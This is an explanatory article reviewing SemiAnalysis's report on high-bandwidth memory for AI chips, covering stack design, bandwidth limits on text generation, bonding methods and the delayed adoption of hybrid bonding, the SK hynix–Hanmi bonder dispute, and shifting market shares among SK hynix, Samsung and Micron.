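# SemiAnalysis's "Scaling the Memory Wall": High-Bandwidth Memory, Its Suppliers and Its Limits on AI Chips

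## The report and the memory it describes

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of chips stacked on top of one another and placed directly beside a processor. The leading chips for training and running AI models all depend on it. HBM stores the model while the processor works, and how fast data can move between the memory and the processor often determines how fast a chatbot writes. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it.

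On 12 August 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis published *Scaling the Memory Wall*, a long report by Patel, Xie and Bennett with two further authors. It covers how factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), who buys it and where the technology is heading. Its central claim is that memory is always the next bottleneck, because developers build larger models as soon as chips have room for them.

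SemiAnalysis sells forecasts as well as articles. Patel and colleagues refer readers to the firm's Accelerator Model for the numbers behind the demand charts. This dataset projects HBM demand for each chip, as well as prices, revenue and factory capacity for each memory maker. Most readers therefore can't see how a firm with a commercial interest in its forecasts calculated them. The forecasts are still worth considering, but later events will test them better than anything in the text.

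The report is free to read up to a passage on how training uses memory, and the rest is for subscribers. According to the free part, the rest covers OpenAI's chip project, custom base dies (the bottom layer of an HBM stack), the shortage of "shoreline" at the edge of the processor and ways to relieve it, computing circuits placed under the memory, and Samsung's struggles as a supplier. The authors also promise subscribers one technical change that might reverse the trend towards more HBM, but they don't name it.

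### The memory wall

Engineers use the phrase "memory wall" for a gap that has widened for decades between how fast processors can do arithmetic and how fast memory can supply them with numbers. The market research firm TrendForce estimates in *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025) that the computing power of GPUs (the type of processor that does most AI work) grew 60,000-fold over 20 years, while the bandwidth of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, grew 100-fold. Those figures equal average growth of about 73% and 26% a year. The memory consultant Marc Greenberg (2025), in the conference talk *HBM*, gives a slower rate for data-centre AI processors of 2.7-fold every two years, which would still compound to about 20,000-fold over 20 years.

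Part of the problem is the memory cell. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in a capacitor, with a transistor as the gate. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024), which SemiAnalysis published a year earlier, describes how a chip reads a cell. A freshly written capacitor holds about 40,000 electrons. When the gate opens, that charge spreads along a wire with about five times the cell's capacitance, and an amplifier at the end of the wire has to detect what is left. A smaller cell stores less charge, and a smaller amplifier is worse at detecting it. DRAM density once doubled every 18 months but now takes about ten years to double.

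HBM keeps the memory cell largely unchanged and adds wires, which is expensive. The 2024 article put HBM at three or more times the price of standard DDR5 memory per gigabyte, and at over half the manufacturing cost of Nvidia's H100, the best-known AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

### Inside a stack

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The DRAM dies in an HBM stack are 30 to 50 micrometres thick, according to TrendForce. When the SemiAnalysis report came out, a stack had 8 or 12 of these dies and was called 8-high or 12-high. The base die sits beneath them and connects them to the processor. Chip foundries have begun to make the base die for the newest generation of HBM.

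Through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical conductors that pass through a die, carry signals and power up the stack. Every DRAM die has them except the top one, which has no die above it. Solder joints called microbumps link each die to the next, and makers disagree about how best to form them. The vias take up space that could hold memory cells. Patel and colleagues report that SK hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, while a DDR4 die from the same company stores 0.296.

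Delivering power through the stack is a separate design problem. The charge in a DRAM cell leaks away, so the chip must rewrite every cell many times a second, and these refreshes draw a lot of current through the full height of the stack. For HBM3E, the generation in most AI chips of 2025, SK hynix spread the power vias around the die instead of keeping them in two banks. The new layout had almost six times as many vias and cut the voltage drop on one supply line by up to 75%.

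What sets HBM apart from other memory is the width of its connection. A DRAM chip of the kind used in phones has 16 data lines. An HBM die has 256, and the stack as a whole presents 1,024 to the processor. No single line needs to be especially fast. In HBM3 each one carries 6.4 gigabits per second, and the bandwidth of the stack follows by multiplication:

1,024 lines × 6.4 Gb/s ÷ 8 bits per byte = 819 GB/s

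A DDR4 module, for comparison, reaches about 25.6 GB/s.

An HBM3E stack needs over 1,000 wires to the processor, not counting those for power and control. These wires must be packed more closely than an ordinary circuit board allows, so chipmakers mount the processor and its stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. The best-known version of this packaging is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC.

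Short wires save time and energy, so the stack has to sit right next to the processor. Putting it on top would make the wires shorter still, but processors run hot and, as Greenberg notes, DRAM degrades at around 85°C. The stacks therefore go along the processor's edges, known as the shoreline. HBM can use only two of the four edges, because the other two carry the connections to the rest of the system. Greenberg estimates that HBM4, the newest generation in production, moves about 1.5 terabits per second for each millimetre of edge. A stack delivering 2 terabytes per second therefore takes up about 11 mm, and a processor soon runs out of room. Stacking fits more memory along the same length of edge.

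### What the processor reads for each token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the GPU reads the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. It also reads the KV cache, a stored record of the earlier tokens in the conversation, so that it can compare the new token with everything before it. It then adds an entry for the new token, so the next step has slightly more to read. The GPU does little arithmetic on each number, often one multiplication and one addition, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. Patel and colleagues conclude that memory bandwidth limits most text generation.

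Suppose that weights and cache fill the memory and that the GPU must read all of it for every step. The shortest possible time for a step is then the memory's capacity divided by its bandwidth.

| Nvidia chip | HBM capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all once |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3 TB/s | 27 ms |
| GB200 (per GPU) | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 24 ms |
| Rubin, as announced | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 13 ms |
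| Rubin, as revised | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 15 ms |

Rubin, the GPU that Nvidia began shipping in 2026, has two rows because the company lowered its specification. Amir (2026) reported the change at the end of October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports that the specified bandwidth of each GPU fell from 22 TB/s to 19.2 TB/s, with capacity unchanged in the main 72-GPU system.

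In the first two rows, capacity rose 2.4-fold and bandwidth 2.7-fold from the H100 to the GB200. A developer who grew a model to fill the new memory would therefore have seen almost no gain in speed. SemiAnalysis calls the habit of filling whatever memory is available "memory-Parkinson", after the rule that work expands to fill the time available. The report offers no measurements of this habit, so the claim is an informed observation. Rubin departs from the pattern because its bandwidth, even after the cut, grew much faster than its capacity.

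In practice a GPU rarely serves one person. Operators group many conversations into a batch, and the GPU then reads the weights once per step for all of them. Each conversation still has its own KV cache. With W for the size of the weights, K for the cache of one conversation, n for the number of conversations and B for bandwidth, a step takes at least

(W + n × K) ÷ B

To use invented round numbers, an H100 might hold 60 GB of weights and 0.5 GB of cache per conversation. With one conversation, the GPU reads 60.5 GB in about 20 ms and produces about 50 tokens a second. With 40, it reads 80 GB in 27 ms and produces a total of 1,500 tokens a second. Each user waits a third longer for each token, but total output rises thirtyfold. If the conversations lengthen until each cache takes 5 GB, only four fit in memory, and output drops to 150 tokens a second.

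This is why capacity matters as well as bandwidth, and why long chains of reasoning are expensive to serve. Patel and colleagues say operators have coped with reasoning models partly by running smaller batches, which are somewhat less economical.

Operators can also move part of the KV cache out of HBM. They keep active conversations in HBM, put those they need less often in ordinary DRAM and send the rest to solid-state drives. Nvidia supplies software for this. SemiAnalysis argues that offloading does not compete with HBM, just as ordinary DRAM never reduced the demand for the small, fast caches inside a processor. The analogy is reasonable, but offloading does lower the amount of HBM each idle user uses, so demand holds steady only if operators fill the freed space with more users or longer conversations.

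Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, also moves all its data through HBM. The GPU reads the weights, writes out each layer's intermediate results, reads them back to work out how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. But it processes many tokens together, so it does far more arithmetic with each weight it reads than in text generation. Greenberg explains the difference with the roofline model, in which a chip's speed is limited by either its peak rate of arithmetic or its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations it performs on each byte it reads, whichever is lower. Pre-training usually reaches the arithmetic limit first. Batching also lets the GPU do more arithmetic with each weight it reads during text generation, but it must still read each conversation's cache separately.

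Patel and colleagues add that the memory wall increasingly limits training too, as developers devote more of their computing to reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Producing those attempts is text generation, so it needs the same high memory bandwidth.

### Three ways to add memory

The report names three changes chipmakers can make, each with a different effect: using newer generations of HBM, putting more layers in each stack, or placing more stacks around each processor.

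The standards body JEDEC set HBM3's speed at 6.4 Gb/s per line. Tom's Hardware's *HBM3 Spec Reaches 819 GBps of Bandwidth and 64GB of Capacity* gives stack capacities of 4 GB to 64 GB. The design-software supplier Siemens (2026) lists a maximum of 1.33 TB/s per stack for HBM3E, or about 10.4 Gb/s per line. JEDEC doubled the number of lines in HBM4. HBM4E is at the sample stage. Samsung has shipped 12-layer stacks to customers, and DIGITIMES reports samples of the same height and capacity from SK hynix.

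| Generation | Data lines | Speed per line | Bandwidth per stack | DRAM layers and capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.2 Gb/s | 0.41 TB/s | – |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 Gb/s | 0.82 TB/s | 4 to 16 layers, 4 to 64 GB |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | up to about 10.4 Gb/s | up to 1.33 TB/s | 8 or 12 layers |
| HBM4 (standard) | 2,048 | 8 Gb/s | 2 TB/s | 4 to 16 layers, up to 64 GB |
| HBM4E (Samsung samples) | 2,048 | 14 Gb/s, up to 16 | 3.6 TB/s | 12 layers, 48 GB |

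A new generation of HBM mostly increases bandwidth. The HBM4 standard specifies a lower speed per line than the fastest HBM3E, but it has much higher total bandwidth because it has twice as many lines. The HBM3 and HBM4 standards both limit a stack to 64 GB, and in practice the gain in capacity comes from denser dies. Samsung's 12-layer HBM4E holds 48 GB, over 30% more than its predecessor. A chipmaker can also benefit from better memory without designing a new generation of processor. Nvidia's H200 belongs to the same family as the H100 but, as Epoch AI notes, has 76% more memory.

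Adding layers to a stack increases its capacity but not its bandwidth. Samsung plans HBM4E stacks of 8, 12 and 16 layers, with capacities of 32, 48 and 64 GB. All three would connect to the processor through the same number of lines, 2,048, so at 3.6 TB/s it would take about 18 ms to read the full 16-layer stack and 9 ms to read the 8-layer one. The taller stack would help an operator who needs to fit in more conversations, but not one whose users complain that the model writes too slowly.

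More stacks add capacity and bandwidth but take up more shoreline. Each Rubin GPU has eight HBM4 stacks, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), a Korean news report from December on Nvidia's shipments. Nvidia's datasheet lists 20.7 TB of HBM4 across 72 GPUs, or 288 GB per GPU and 36 GB per stack. That is twelve layers of the smaller of the two die sizes in the HBM4 standard. The revised, lower bandwidth works out to 2.4 TB/s per stack, or 9.4 Gb/s per line, which is still faster than the standard's 8 Gb/s. The original target needed 10.7 Gb/s, and Samsung says its HBM4 reached 11.7 Gb/s in tests.

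SemiAnalysis expected Rubin Ultra, the successor planned for 2027, to combine all three methods. Wccftech described the design as four large processor dies with 16 sites for HBM4E and 1 TB of memory in total. By September 2026, however, Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, was reporting a move to shorter stacks.

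## How memory stacks are bonded, and the delay of hybrid bonding

One bad joint between two dies can ruin a whole HBM stack. Samsung and Micron press the dies together one at a time, while SK hynix melts all the joints in a single step. The memory makers are also developing hybrid bonding, which needs no solder. For years the industry has expected it in the next generation of HBM.

### Three ways to join dies

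Samsung and Micron use thermocompression bonding with a non-conductive film (TC-NCF). A machine called a TC bonder places a die on the stack with a layer of film beneath it, then presses and heats it until the solder joins and the film glues the two dies together. It repeats this for each die. SK hynix also used TC-NCF, up to HBM2.

In 2019 SK hynix introduced mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF). The factory stacks all the dies, then heats the stack so that every solder bump melts in one pass. A liquid epoxy compound then fills the gaps and hardens. Patel and colleagues consider this far more productive than putting every layer through a full cycle of heat and pressure, because one heating step handles a whole batch.

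The epoxy also conducts heat better than the film. Because bonding puts less force on the bumps, SK hynix can add more "dummy" bumps, which carry no signals but help spread heat. SK hynix says it can fit up to four times as many as with TC-NCF, and that heat dissipation improved by 36% from HBM2 to HBM2E. The 36% figure compares two generations of memory, so the bonding method may not account for all of the improvement.

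Accounts differ on warpage, the tendency of thin dies to bend. Patel and colleagues say the pressure used in thermocompression helps by steadying the die, while SK hynix lists pressure as a cause of warpage. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), live notes from a chip conference, agrees that MR-MUF copes better with thin dies but ranks the film process ahead on heat and productivity. That ranking contradicts SK hynix's own written account, which is probably more reliable. Wang's *The TC Bonder Drama* (2025) cites a Korean report that Micron's film process needs more expensive machines.

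Hybrid bonding joins the dies directly. Each face has copper pads set in silicon dioxide and is polished almost perfectly flat. A machine places one die on another at room temperature, and heating them above 200°C then bonds oxide to oxide and copper to copper. This eliminates the gap for solder, and heat no longer has to cross a layer of film or epoxy.

Hybrid bonding requires extremely clean surfaces, which makes testing difficult. Manufacturers want to test each die before adding it to an expensive stack, but a test probe can scratch the pads and shed particles. In Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*, Pax Wang of the chip foundry UMC describes one remedy, which is to polish the surface again after testing. That adds another step to a process that already needs new equipment.

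| | TC-NCF | MR-MUF | Hybrid bonding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joints | Solder, one layer at a time | Solder, all layers together | Copper to copper |
| Between the dies | Film | Epoxy compound | Nothing |
| Heat removal | Weakest | Better | Best |
| Main difficulty | Slow, and pressure can damage bumps | Filling narrow gaps, keeping thin dies flat | Cleanliness, polishing, testing and cost |

### What SK hynix does with its bonders

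Patel and colleagues write that SK hynix sidestepped thermocompression bonding, but also that it would soon have been unable to ship HBM without servicing for its thermocompression bonders. Both can be true because SK hynix uses the bonders for less of the process than Samsung or Micron does.

The first 12-layer HBM3, in 2023, needed dies 40% thinner than those in the 8-layer version, and the thinner dies warped. SK hynix responded with "advanced" MR-MUF. As each die is placed on the stack, a brief burst of high heat fuses its bumps to pads on the die below, which holds it flat. Mass reflow and moulding still follow once the stack is complete.

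SK hynix does not name the machine that applies the burst, but TC bonders are built to place a die precisely and heat it briefly. Wang also cites a report that bonders from Hanmi Semiconductor, the South Korean company that long supplied SK hynix, work with both TC-NCF and MR-MUF. So SK hynix still uses TC bonders, though it avoids the slow cycle of heat and pressure on every layer.

### How losses add up

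Patel and colleagues calculate yield, the share of stacks that work, as yⁿ, where y is the probability that each bond succeeds and n is the number of bonds. A stack has one fewer bond than it has layers, so an 8-high stack, which has nine layers including the base die, has eight bonds.

| Success rate per bond | 8-high | 12-high | 16-high | 20-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% | 67% |
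| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 82% |
| 99.6% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 92% |

Patel and colleagues report a yield of 87% for a 12-layer stack with 99% yield per layer. Their formula actually gives 89%, but the error does not affect their argument. For a 20-layer stack to match the 92% yield of an 8-layer one, the failure rate has to fall from one bond in 100 to one in 250.

Real losses grow faster than this, partly because small errors add up. A slight tilt that is harmless over a few layers can put the top of a tall stack out of tolerance. The success rate per bond also tends to fall as stacks grow, since the dies must be thinner and the gaps narrower to fit the same height. If the rate fell from 99% at 12 layers to 98% at 16, yield would drop from 89% to 72%. If the rate stayed at 99%, yield would drop only to 85%.

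The formula covers only bonding. Patel and colleagues think that making the dies causes more loss than bonding does, and a faulty die that passes testing ruins a stack as a bad joint does. SK hynix tests each finished stack before it goes into a package, because a failure found later would also waste the expensive interposer.

### The height limit

Up to HBM3E, JEDEC limited a stack to 720 micrometres (µm). For HBM4 it raised the limit to 775 µm, the standard thickness of the wafers that processors are made from. The two match because one cold plate cools the processor and the memory together, so their tops must be level, as Jaesik Lee, a packaging executive at SK hynix, explained in a talk covered by Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026).

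Dividing the height limit by the number of layers, including the base die, gives roughly the height available for each die and the gap next to it.

| Stack | Height limit | Average room per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 8-high | 720 µm | 80 µm |
| 12-high | 720 µm | 55 µm |
| 16-high | 720 µm | 42 µm |
| 16-high | 775 µm | 46 µm |
| 20-high | 775 µm | 37 µm |
| 20-high | 900 µm (under discussion) | 43 µm |
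| 20-high | 1,000 µm (under discussion) | 48 µm |

Most layers are thinner than the average because the top die has to be thicker to survive handling. The dies in SK hynix's 16-high HBM4 must be thinner than the figure of around 50 µm given by Tom's Hardware, because sixteen dies of that thickness would be 800 µm tall before counting the base die.

The extra 55 µm gave each layer of a 16-high stack only about 3 µm more, but that was enough for manufacturers to keep using solder. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the industry had widely expected 16-high HBM4 to need hybrid bonding, and that the new height limit made hybrid bonding unnecessary.

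### The forecast and the evidence from 2026

JEDEC had already confirmed the 775 µm limit when the SemiAnalysis report appeared. Patel and colleagues said the taller limit had solved the problem of stacking 16 layers and set back hybrid bonding, whose expected debut had already moved from HBM4 to HBM4E. They thought it might slip again. Beyond 16 layers, they thought the likely outcomes were even thinner dies and gaps, or no further growth.

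HBM4 went into production with solder. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026) reports that both companies kept conventional bonding for it. In August 2026 SK hynix said that its 12-high HBM4 was in mass production and that customers were qualifying the 16-high, 48 GB version. The company makes both with MR-MUF. The forecast was right about how makers would build 16-high stacks, but "solved" was a little strong, since the 16-high product was still in qualification a year later. Lee called filling the narrow gaps and controlling warpage the main manufacturing challenges in 16-high stacks.

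In late 2025, SK hynix tested bonding its 16-high HBM4 without flux, the chemical that cleans metal surfaces so that solder will stick. TrendForce reports that the results fell short and that SK hynix told investors it would keep its current method through 16-high HBM4E.

Hybrid bonding has slipped past the report's HBM4E date. Lee said in August that SK hynix did not expect it to be ready for HBM4E, which leaves HBM5 as the earliest generation. TechNews' *三星混合鍵合 HBM 延至 2029 年，瞄準輝達 Feynman 平台一次亮相* (2026) cites industry talk that Samsung may delay volume production until 2029 or 2030, to coincide with Nvidia's planned Feynman GPU. Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reports that cost and process control threaten the HBM5 date too. Dishing is the shallow hollow that polishing can leave in a copper pad, which may keep it from meeting the opposite pad.

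SK hynix still presents hybrid bonding as the way to build stacks of 20 or more layers. A third, higher limit on stack height, which reports describe as still under discussion, could change that. In April, TrendForce's *JEDEC Reportedly Plans to Relax HBM Height Specs to ~900µm* (2026) described a plan that would start with HBM4E. By July, the reported figures were 900 to 1,000 µm for later generations, including 20-high HBM5. In August, Tom's Hardware gave a range of 825 to 900 µm.

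With a 900 µm height limit, a 20-high stack would have about as much room per layer as a 16-high stack under the old 720 µm limit, which the industry considered too tight for solder. With a 1,000 µm limit, it would have slightly more room per layer than today's 16-high HBM4. Either way, chipmakers would have to raise the processor to the same height. Patel and colleagues discuss thicker processor wafers, which existing equipment can't handle, and a raised layer under the processor, which would lengthen the wiring.

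Customers may not need 20-layer stacks soon. A memory executive quoted in the July TrendForce article said talks with customers about even 16-high stacks remained limited, and expected 12-high to stay the mainstream choice for HBM4E. Part of the reason is that denser dies let a shorter stack hold as much memory. StorageReview's *SK hynix at FMS 2026* (2026) describes 12-layer HBM4E displayed beside 16-layer HBM4, both holding 48 GB. Nvidia's reported move to shorter stacks for Rubin Ultra also suggests that demand for taller ones is limited.

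### The case for adopting it sooner

Samsung argued for an earlier switch and in May 2025 publicly committed to hybrid bonding for HBM4, after Korean reports that it was developing a 12-layer version with its equipment subsidiary SEMES. Patel and colleagues dismissed the plan, writing that Samsung often backs the most aggressive technology to catch up and then fails to deliver it. Their skepticism about hybrid bonding in HBM4 proved correct.

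Samsung had reasons to favour hybrid bonding. Without solder gaps, each die can be thicker at the same total height, which makes it easier to handle. TrendForce's *The TC Bonder Dispute* (2025) cites a Korean report that yields fall with conventional bonding at 16 layers or more. Copper pads can also sit closer together than solder bumps. SK hynix says hybrid bonding allows a spacing below 18 µm, which MR-MUF can't achieve. This could become the strongest argument for hybrid bonding if HBM5 doubles the number of data lines again, to 4,096. Patel and colleagues note that HBM does not yet need such dense connections, and that some makers are considering wider spacing to make alignment easier.

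Hybrid bonding improves cooling, but less in a complete package than in the stack alone. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) summarises Samsung's measurements, in which hybrid bonding cut a stack's resistance to heat flow by about 19% compared with thermocompression. In a complete package with two GPU dies and eight stacks, the total resistance for the memory fell by only 3.5% with air cooling and 7.7% with liquid cooling, because much of the heat's path to the coolant lies outside the stack. Samsung estimates that the package could draw about 4% more power at the same temperature. Samsung has been the method's most vocal supporter, so it had little reason to understate the gain.

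Samsung and SK hynix are also testing separate structures that draw heat out of the memory. SK hynix is aiming to cut thermal resistance by over 30% with its version, called iHBM. That target isn't directly comparable with Samsung's measurements, but cooler stacks would remove one reason to adopt hybrid bonding quickly.

The toolmakers Applied Materials and EV Group bonded whole wafers with pads 0.45 µm apart, and 98% of their test chains, each with 20 million links, worked. Intel bonded wafers at 175°C and 200°C, which would be gentler on memory, but electrical yield was only around 60% in two of three samples. These results may not apply to HBM, because its makers want to select good dies and stack them individually. SK hynix has built a working 12-high stack with hybrid bonding but withheld its yield, according to Wccftech's *SK hynix verifies 12 die hybrid bonded HBM stack*.

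Hybrid bonding machines are expensive. In March 2026, industry sources cited by Tom's Hardware said SK hynix had ordered its first hybrid bonding system for mass production, a single line with tools from Applied Materials and Besi, for about 20 billion won ($15 million). A TC bonder costs about 3.5 to 4 billion won. The first maker to switch would also have to compete on price with rivals still using solder.

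One compromise would be to hybrid-bond dies in pairs, face to face, and join the pairs with microbumps. A 16-high stack would then have about half as many solder gaps, and factories could keep using their existing bonders.

### The dispute over SK hynix's bonders

The delay keeps memory makers dependent on TC bonders, which put SK hynix in an awkward position in 2025. Hanmi had committed to making these machines for HBM while larger toolmakers ignored the market. By early 2025, Hanmi held about 90% of the market for HBM3E bonders, according to Korean reports cited by TrendForce (2025).

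According to Patel and colleagues, Hanmi was SK hynix's only supplier of bonding machines until the autumn of 2024, when SK hynix placed a large order with Hanmi's rival Hanwha, allegedly at a higher price. Hanmi was furious, and in early April 2025 it withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's factories. Hanwha's machines had not yet arrived, and a batch from a third supplier, ASMPT of Singapore, did not work for 12-high HBM3E. SK hynix gave in and placed a small order with Hanmi, which sent its engineers back.

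Korean and Taiwanese reporting confirms the withdrawal but dates the Hanwha order differently. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Semitek signs TC Bonder contract for SK Hynix HBM manufacturing* reports that Hanwha passed SK hynix's final quality test in March 2025 and won two contracts that month, worth 42 billion won in total. The autumn order was probably the one to ASMPT, as SK hynix had been buying from that company since 2024. Patel and colleagues repeat the complaint that Hanwha had not qualified for HBM bound for Nvidia. Passing SK hynix's test casts some doubt on this, but it may not have been enough to qualify.

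Patel and colleagues also leave out Hanmi's price rise. Tsai and Ke, in *Hanmi hikes TCB equipment prices by nearly 30% for SK Hynix*, describe it as the first since 2017. Hanmi also began charging for maintenance that had been free. It could risk a quarrel with SK Hynix because Micron was reportedly buying around 50 of its bonders. One Korean outlet suggested that Hanmi had moved its engineers to serve Micron, which would make their withdrawal from SK Hynix partly a business decision.

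The order that settled the dispute was not obviously a token one, either. In *Hanmi engineers return to SK Hynix after US$30.7 million TCB order*, Tsai and Wang value it at slightly more than Hanwha's two contracts, which DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix-Hanmi alliance fractures as Korean memory giant seeks new suppliers* puts at about $29.6 million.

Hanmi had leverage over SK hynix because it serviced machines that SK hynix already owned and could not quickly replace. Patel and colleagues estimated that without this servicing, SK hynix would have had to stop shipments within months, if not weeks. Hanwha's first bonders were due by July, so SK hynix faced up to three months with no proven alternative for its most advanced stacks. Micron and Samsung could not have made up the shortfall quickly, so a dispute with one toolmaker could have delayed AI chips around the world.

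SK hynix has since spread its orders among suppliers. In November 2025 it bought seven bonders for HBM4 from ASMPT, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025). In June 2026 it ordered from Hanmi again, for 44.2 billion won, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix orders new equipment worth $28.7 mil. for next-gen HBM4* (2026). Hanmi and Hanwha are suing each other over bonder patents, and a ruling against either could again narrow SK hynix's choice of suppliers.

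## The three suppliers and the new base dies

In August 2025 Patel and colleagues treated SK hynix as the leader in HBM, Micron as a surprise success and Samsung as the laggard. All three got far lower yields from HBM than from ordinary DRAM. High prices more than made up for the losses at SK hynix and Micron, but Samsung's yields were even lower, and it had often promised ambitious technology and failed to deliver it. A year later Samsung's share of HBM revenue had more than doubled, and by one estimate Samsung has since overtaken SK hynix.

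### Carrying power up the stack

SemiAnalysis attributes much of the difference between the makers to how they carry power through their through-silicon vias (TSVs). Current enters an HBM stack at the bottom, so the TSVs in the lowest dies carry the supply for every die above them. The TSVs have some resistance, so the voltage falls as current flows up the stack. Engineers call this loss the IR drop because it equals current (I) times resistance (R). The top dies get the lowest voltage, and a circuit with too little voltage runs slowly or makes errors.

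The loss grows faster than the height of the stack. Suppose that each of n dies draws a current I, and that the vias between one level and the next have resistance R. The lowest vias carry n × I, the next carry (n − 1) × I, and so on up. The total drop at the top die is then

I × R × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

That comes to 36 × I × R for 8 dies and 136 × I × R for 16 dies, nearly four times as much. This is a worst case, because dies in a real stack don't all draw their peak current at the same moment.

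Adding vias helps because six equal vias side by side have a sixth of the resistance of one. SK hynix used nearly six times as many vias in HBM3E, which should have cut the loss in the vias by up to 83%. The reported improvement was up to 75%, on the supply line that opens the gates of the memory cells. The gap is unsurprising because the current must also cross the wiring on each die. SK hynix made room for the extra vias by shrinking the supporting circuits around the cells. *A 48GB 16-High 1280GB/s HBM3E DRAM with All-Around Power TSV* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2024) presents the layout in a 16-layer design, where the extra vias matter more than in the usual 8 or 12 layers.

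Micron never offered standard HBM3. Patel and colleagues attribute its sudden success with HBM3E to its work on TSVs and power delivery. They think this work may also explain Micron's claim to use 30% less power than rivals, though they note that nobody had verified the claim. They give no TSV counts for Micron, so their explanation is closer to an educated guess here than it is for SK hynix.

Samsung has since reworked its own power network for HBM4E, splitting one large block of power wiring into four and giving the current more direct routes, according to TrendForce. Samsung says this improved IR drop by 41% and cut metal wiring defects by 97% compared with HBM4.

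### How the ranking changed

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) tracks each maker's share of HBM revenue.

| Quarter | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| July–September 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| October–December 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| January–March 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| April–June 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

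News reports often give different market shares for the second quarter of 2025, also from Counterpoint Research: 62% for SK hynix, 21% for Micron and 17% for Samsung. Counterpoint Research's *Samsung's Q2 2025 Memory Performance Disappoints but Signals H2 Recovery* (2025) shows that the 17% is a share of bits shipped, though Samsung comes last on either measure.

The report therefore ranked the suppliers correctly for the quarter before it was published. But Samsung passed Micron in revenue in the quarter it was published, well before HBM4 went on sale. Yields were only part of Samsung's problem. Its share of bits had fallen from 41% over a year, and Counterpoint names restrictions on exports to China as one of the main reasons.

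The broker Bernstein estimates that HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein based its estimates on South Korean export statistics for the provinces where each company produces HBM. Its growth rates, 33% for Samsung and 11% for SK hynix, imply that the two were almost level a quarter earlier, at about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion. Counterpoint, however, estimated that SK hynix was far ahead in that quarter. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares still puts SK hynix ahead by about five to four. Samsung is growing faster, but whether it has taken the lead depends on which firm's second-quarter estimate is correct.

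Samsung's own statements are more modest than Bernstein's estimate. In July, the company said its HBM share could approach its share of the whole DRAM market in the second half of the year (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). In October, it said it had already reached that level. TrendForce puts Samsung's third-quarter DRAM share at 37.8% (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). If Samsung's HBM share were the same and Micron kept its 18%, SK hynix would have about 44%.

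Several forecasts put Samsung ahead in HBM market share in 2027. Chen (2026), in *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027*, attributes this to the strength of Samsung's HBM4. The bank UBS expects Samsung to ship 41% of HBM bits and SK hynix 39%. That two-point lead is well within the error of such forecasts, and the company that ships the most bits may not earn the most revenue.

### Qualifying HBM4 at Nvidia

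Nvidia is the largest buyer of HBM, and a maker's stacks must pass Nvidia's tests before they can go into its GPUs. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article published in March, reports that Nvidia asked for about 11 Gb/s per data line for HBM4. That gives a stack 2.8 TB/s, compared with 2 TB/s under the JEDEC standard. The makers struggled to reach this speed with acceptable yields, and Chiam and colleagues judged that Micron was lagging behind SK hynix and Samsung.

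In June, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that all three makers had qualified and were in production, as reported by 钟 (2026), in *英伟达黄仁勋：三星、SK 海力士、美光通过认证，有资格供应 HBM4 内存*. His statement is most of the public evidence for Micron's approval, and Nvidia has good reason to present its supply as secure. Micron evidently wasn't shut out for being behind in March, though its revenue share slipped that quarter. Nvidia later cut Rubin's bandwidth, lowering the requirement to about 9.4 Gb/s per line, which should also help whichever maker is slowest.

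SK hynix had more trouble than its record suggested. TrendForce reported in June that problems aligning data signals had delayed its certification and pushed full production into the third quarter. SK hynix moved some of the idle capacity to ordinary DRAM. *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Wang, 2026) cites a Korean report that the company then began volume shipments of 12-layer HBM4 to Nvidia at the end of June. The two accounts are consistent if the June shipments were the start of a slow increase toward full production.

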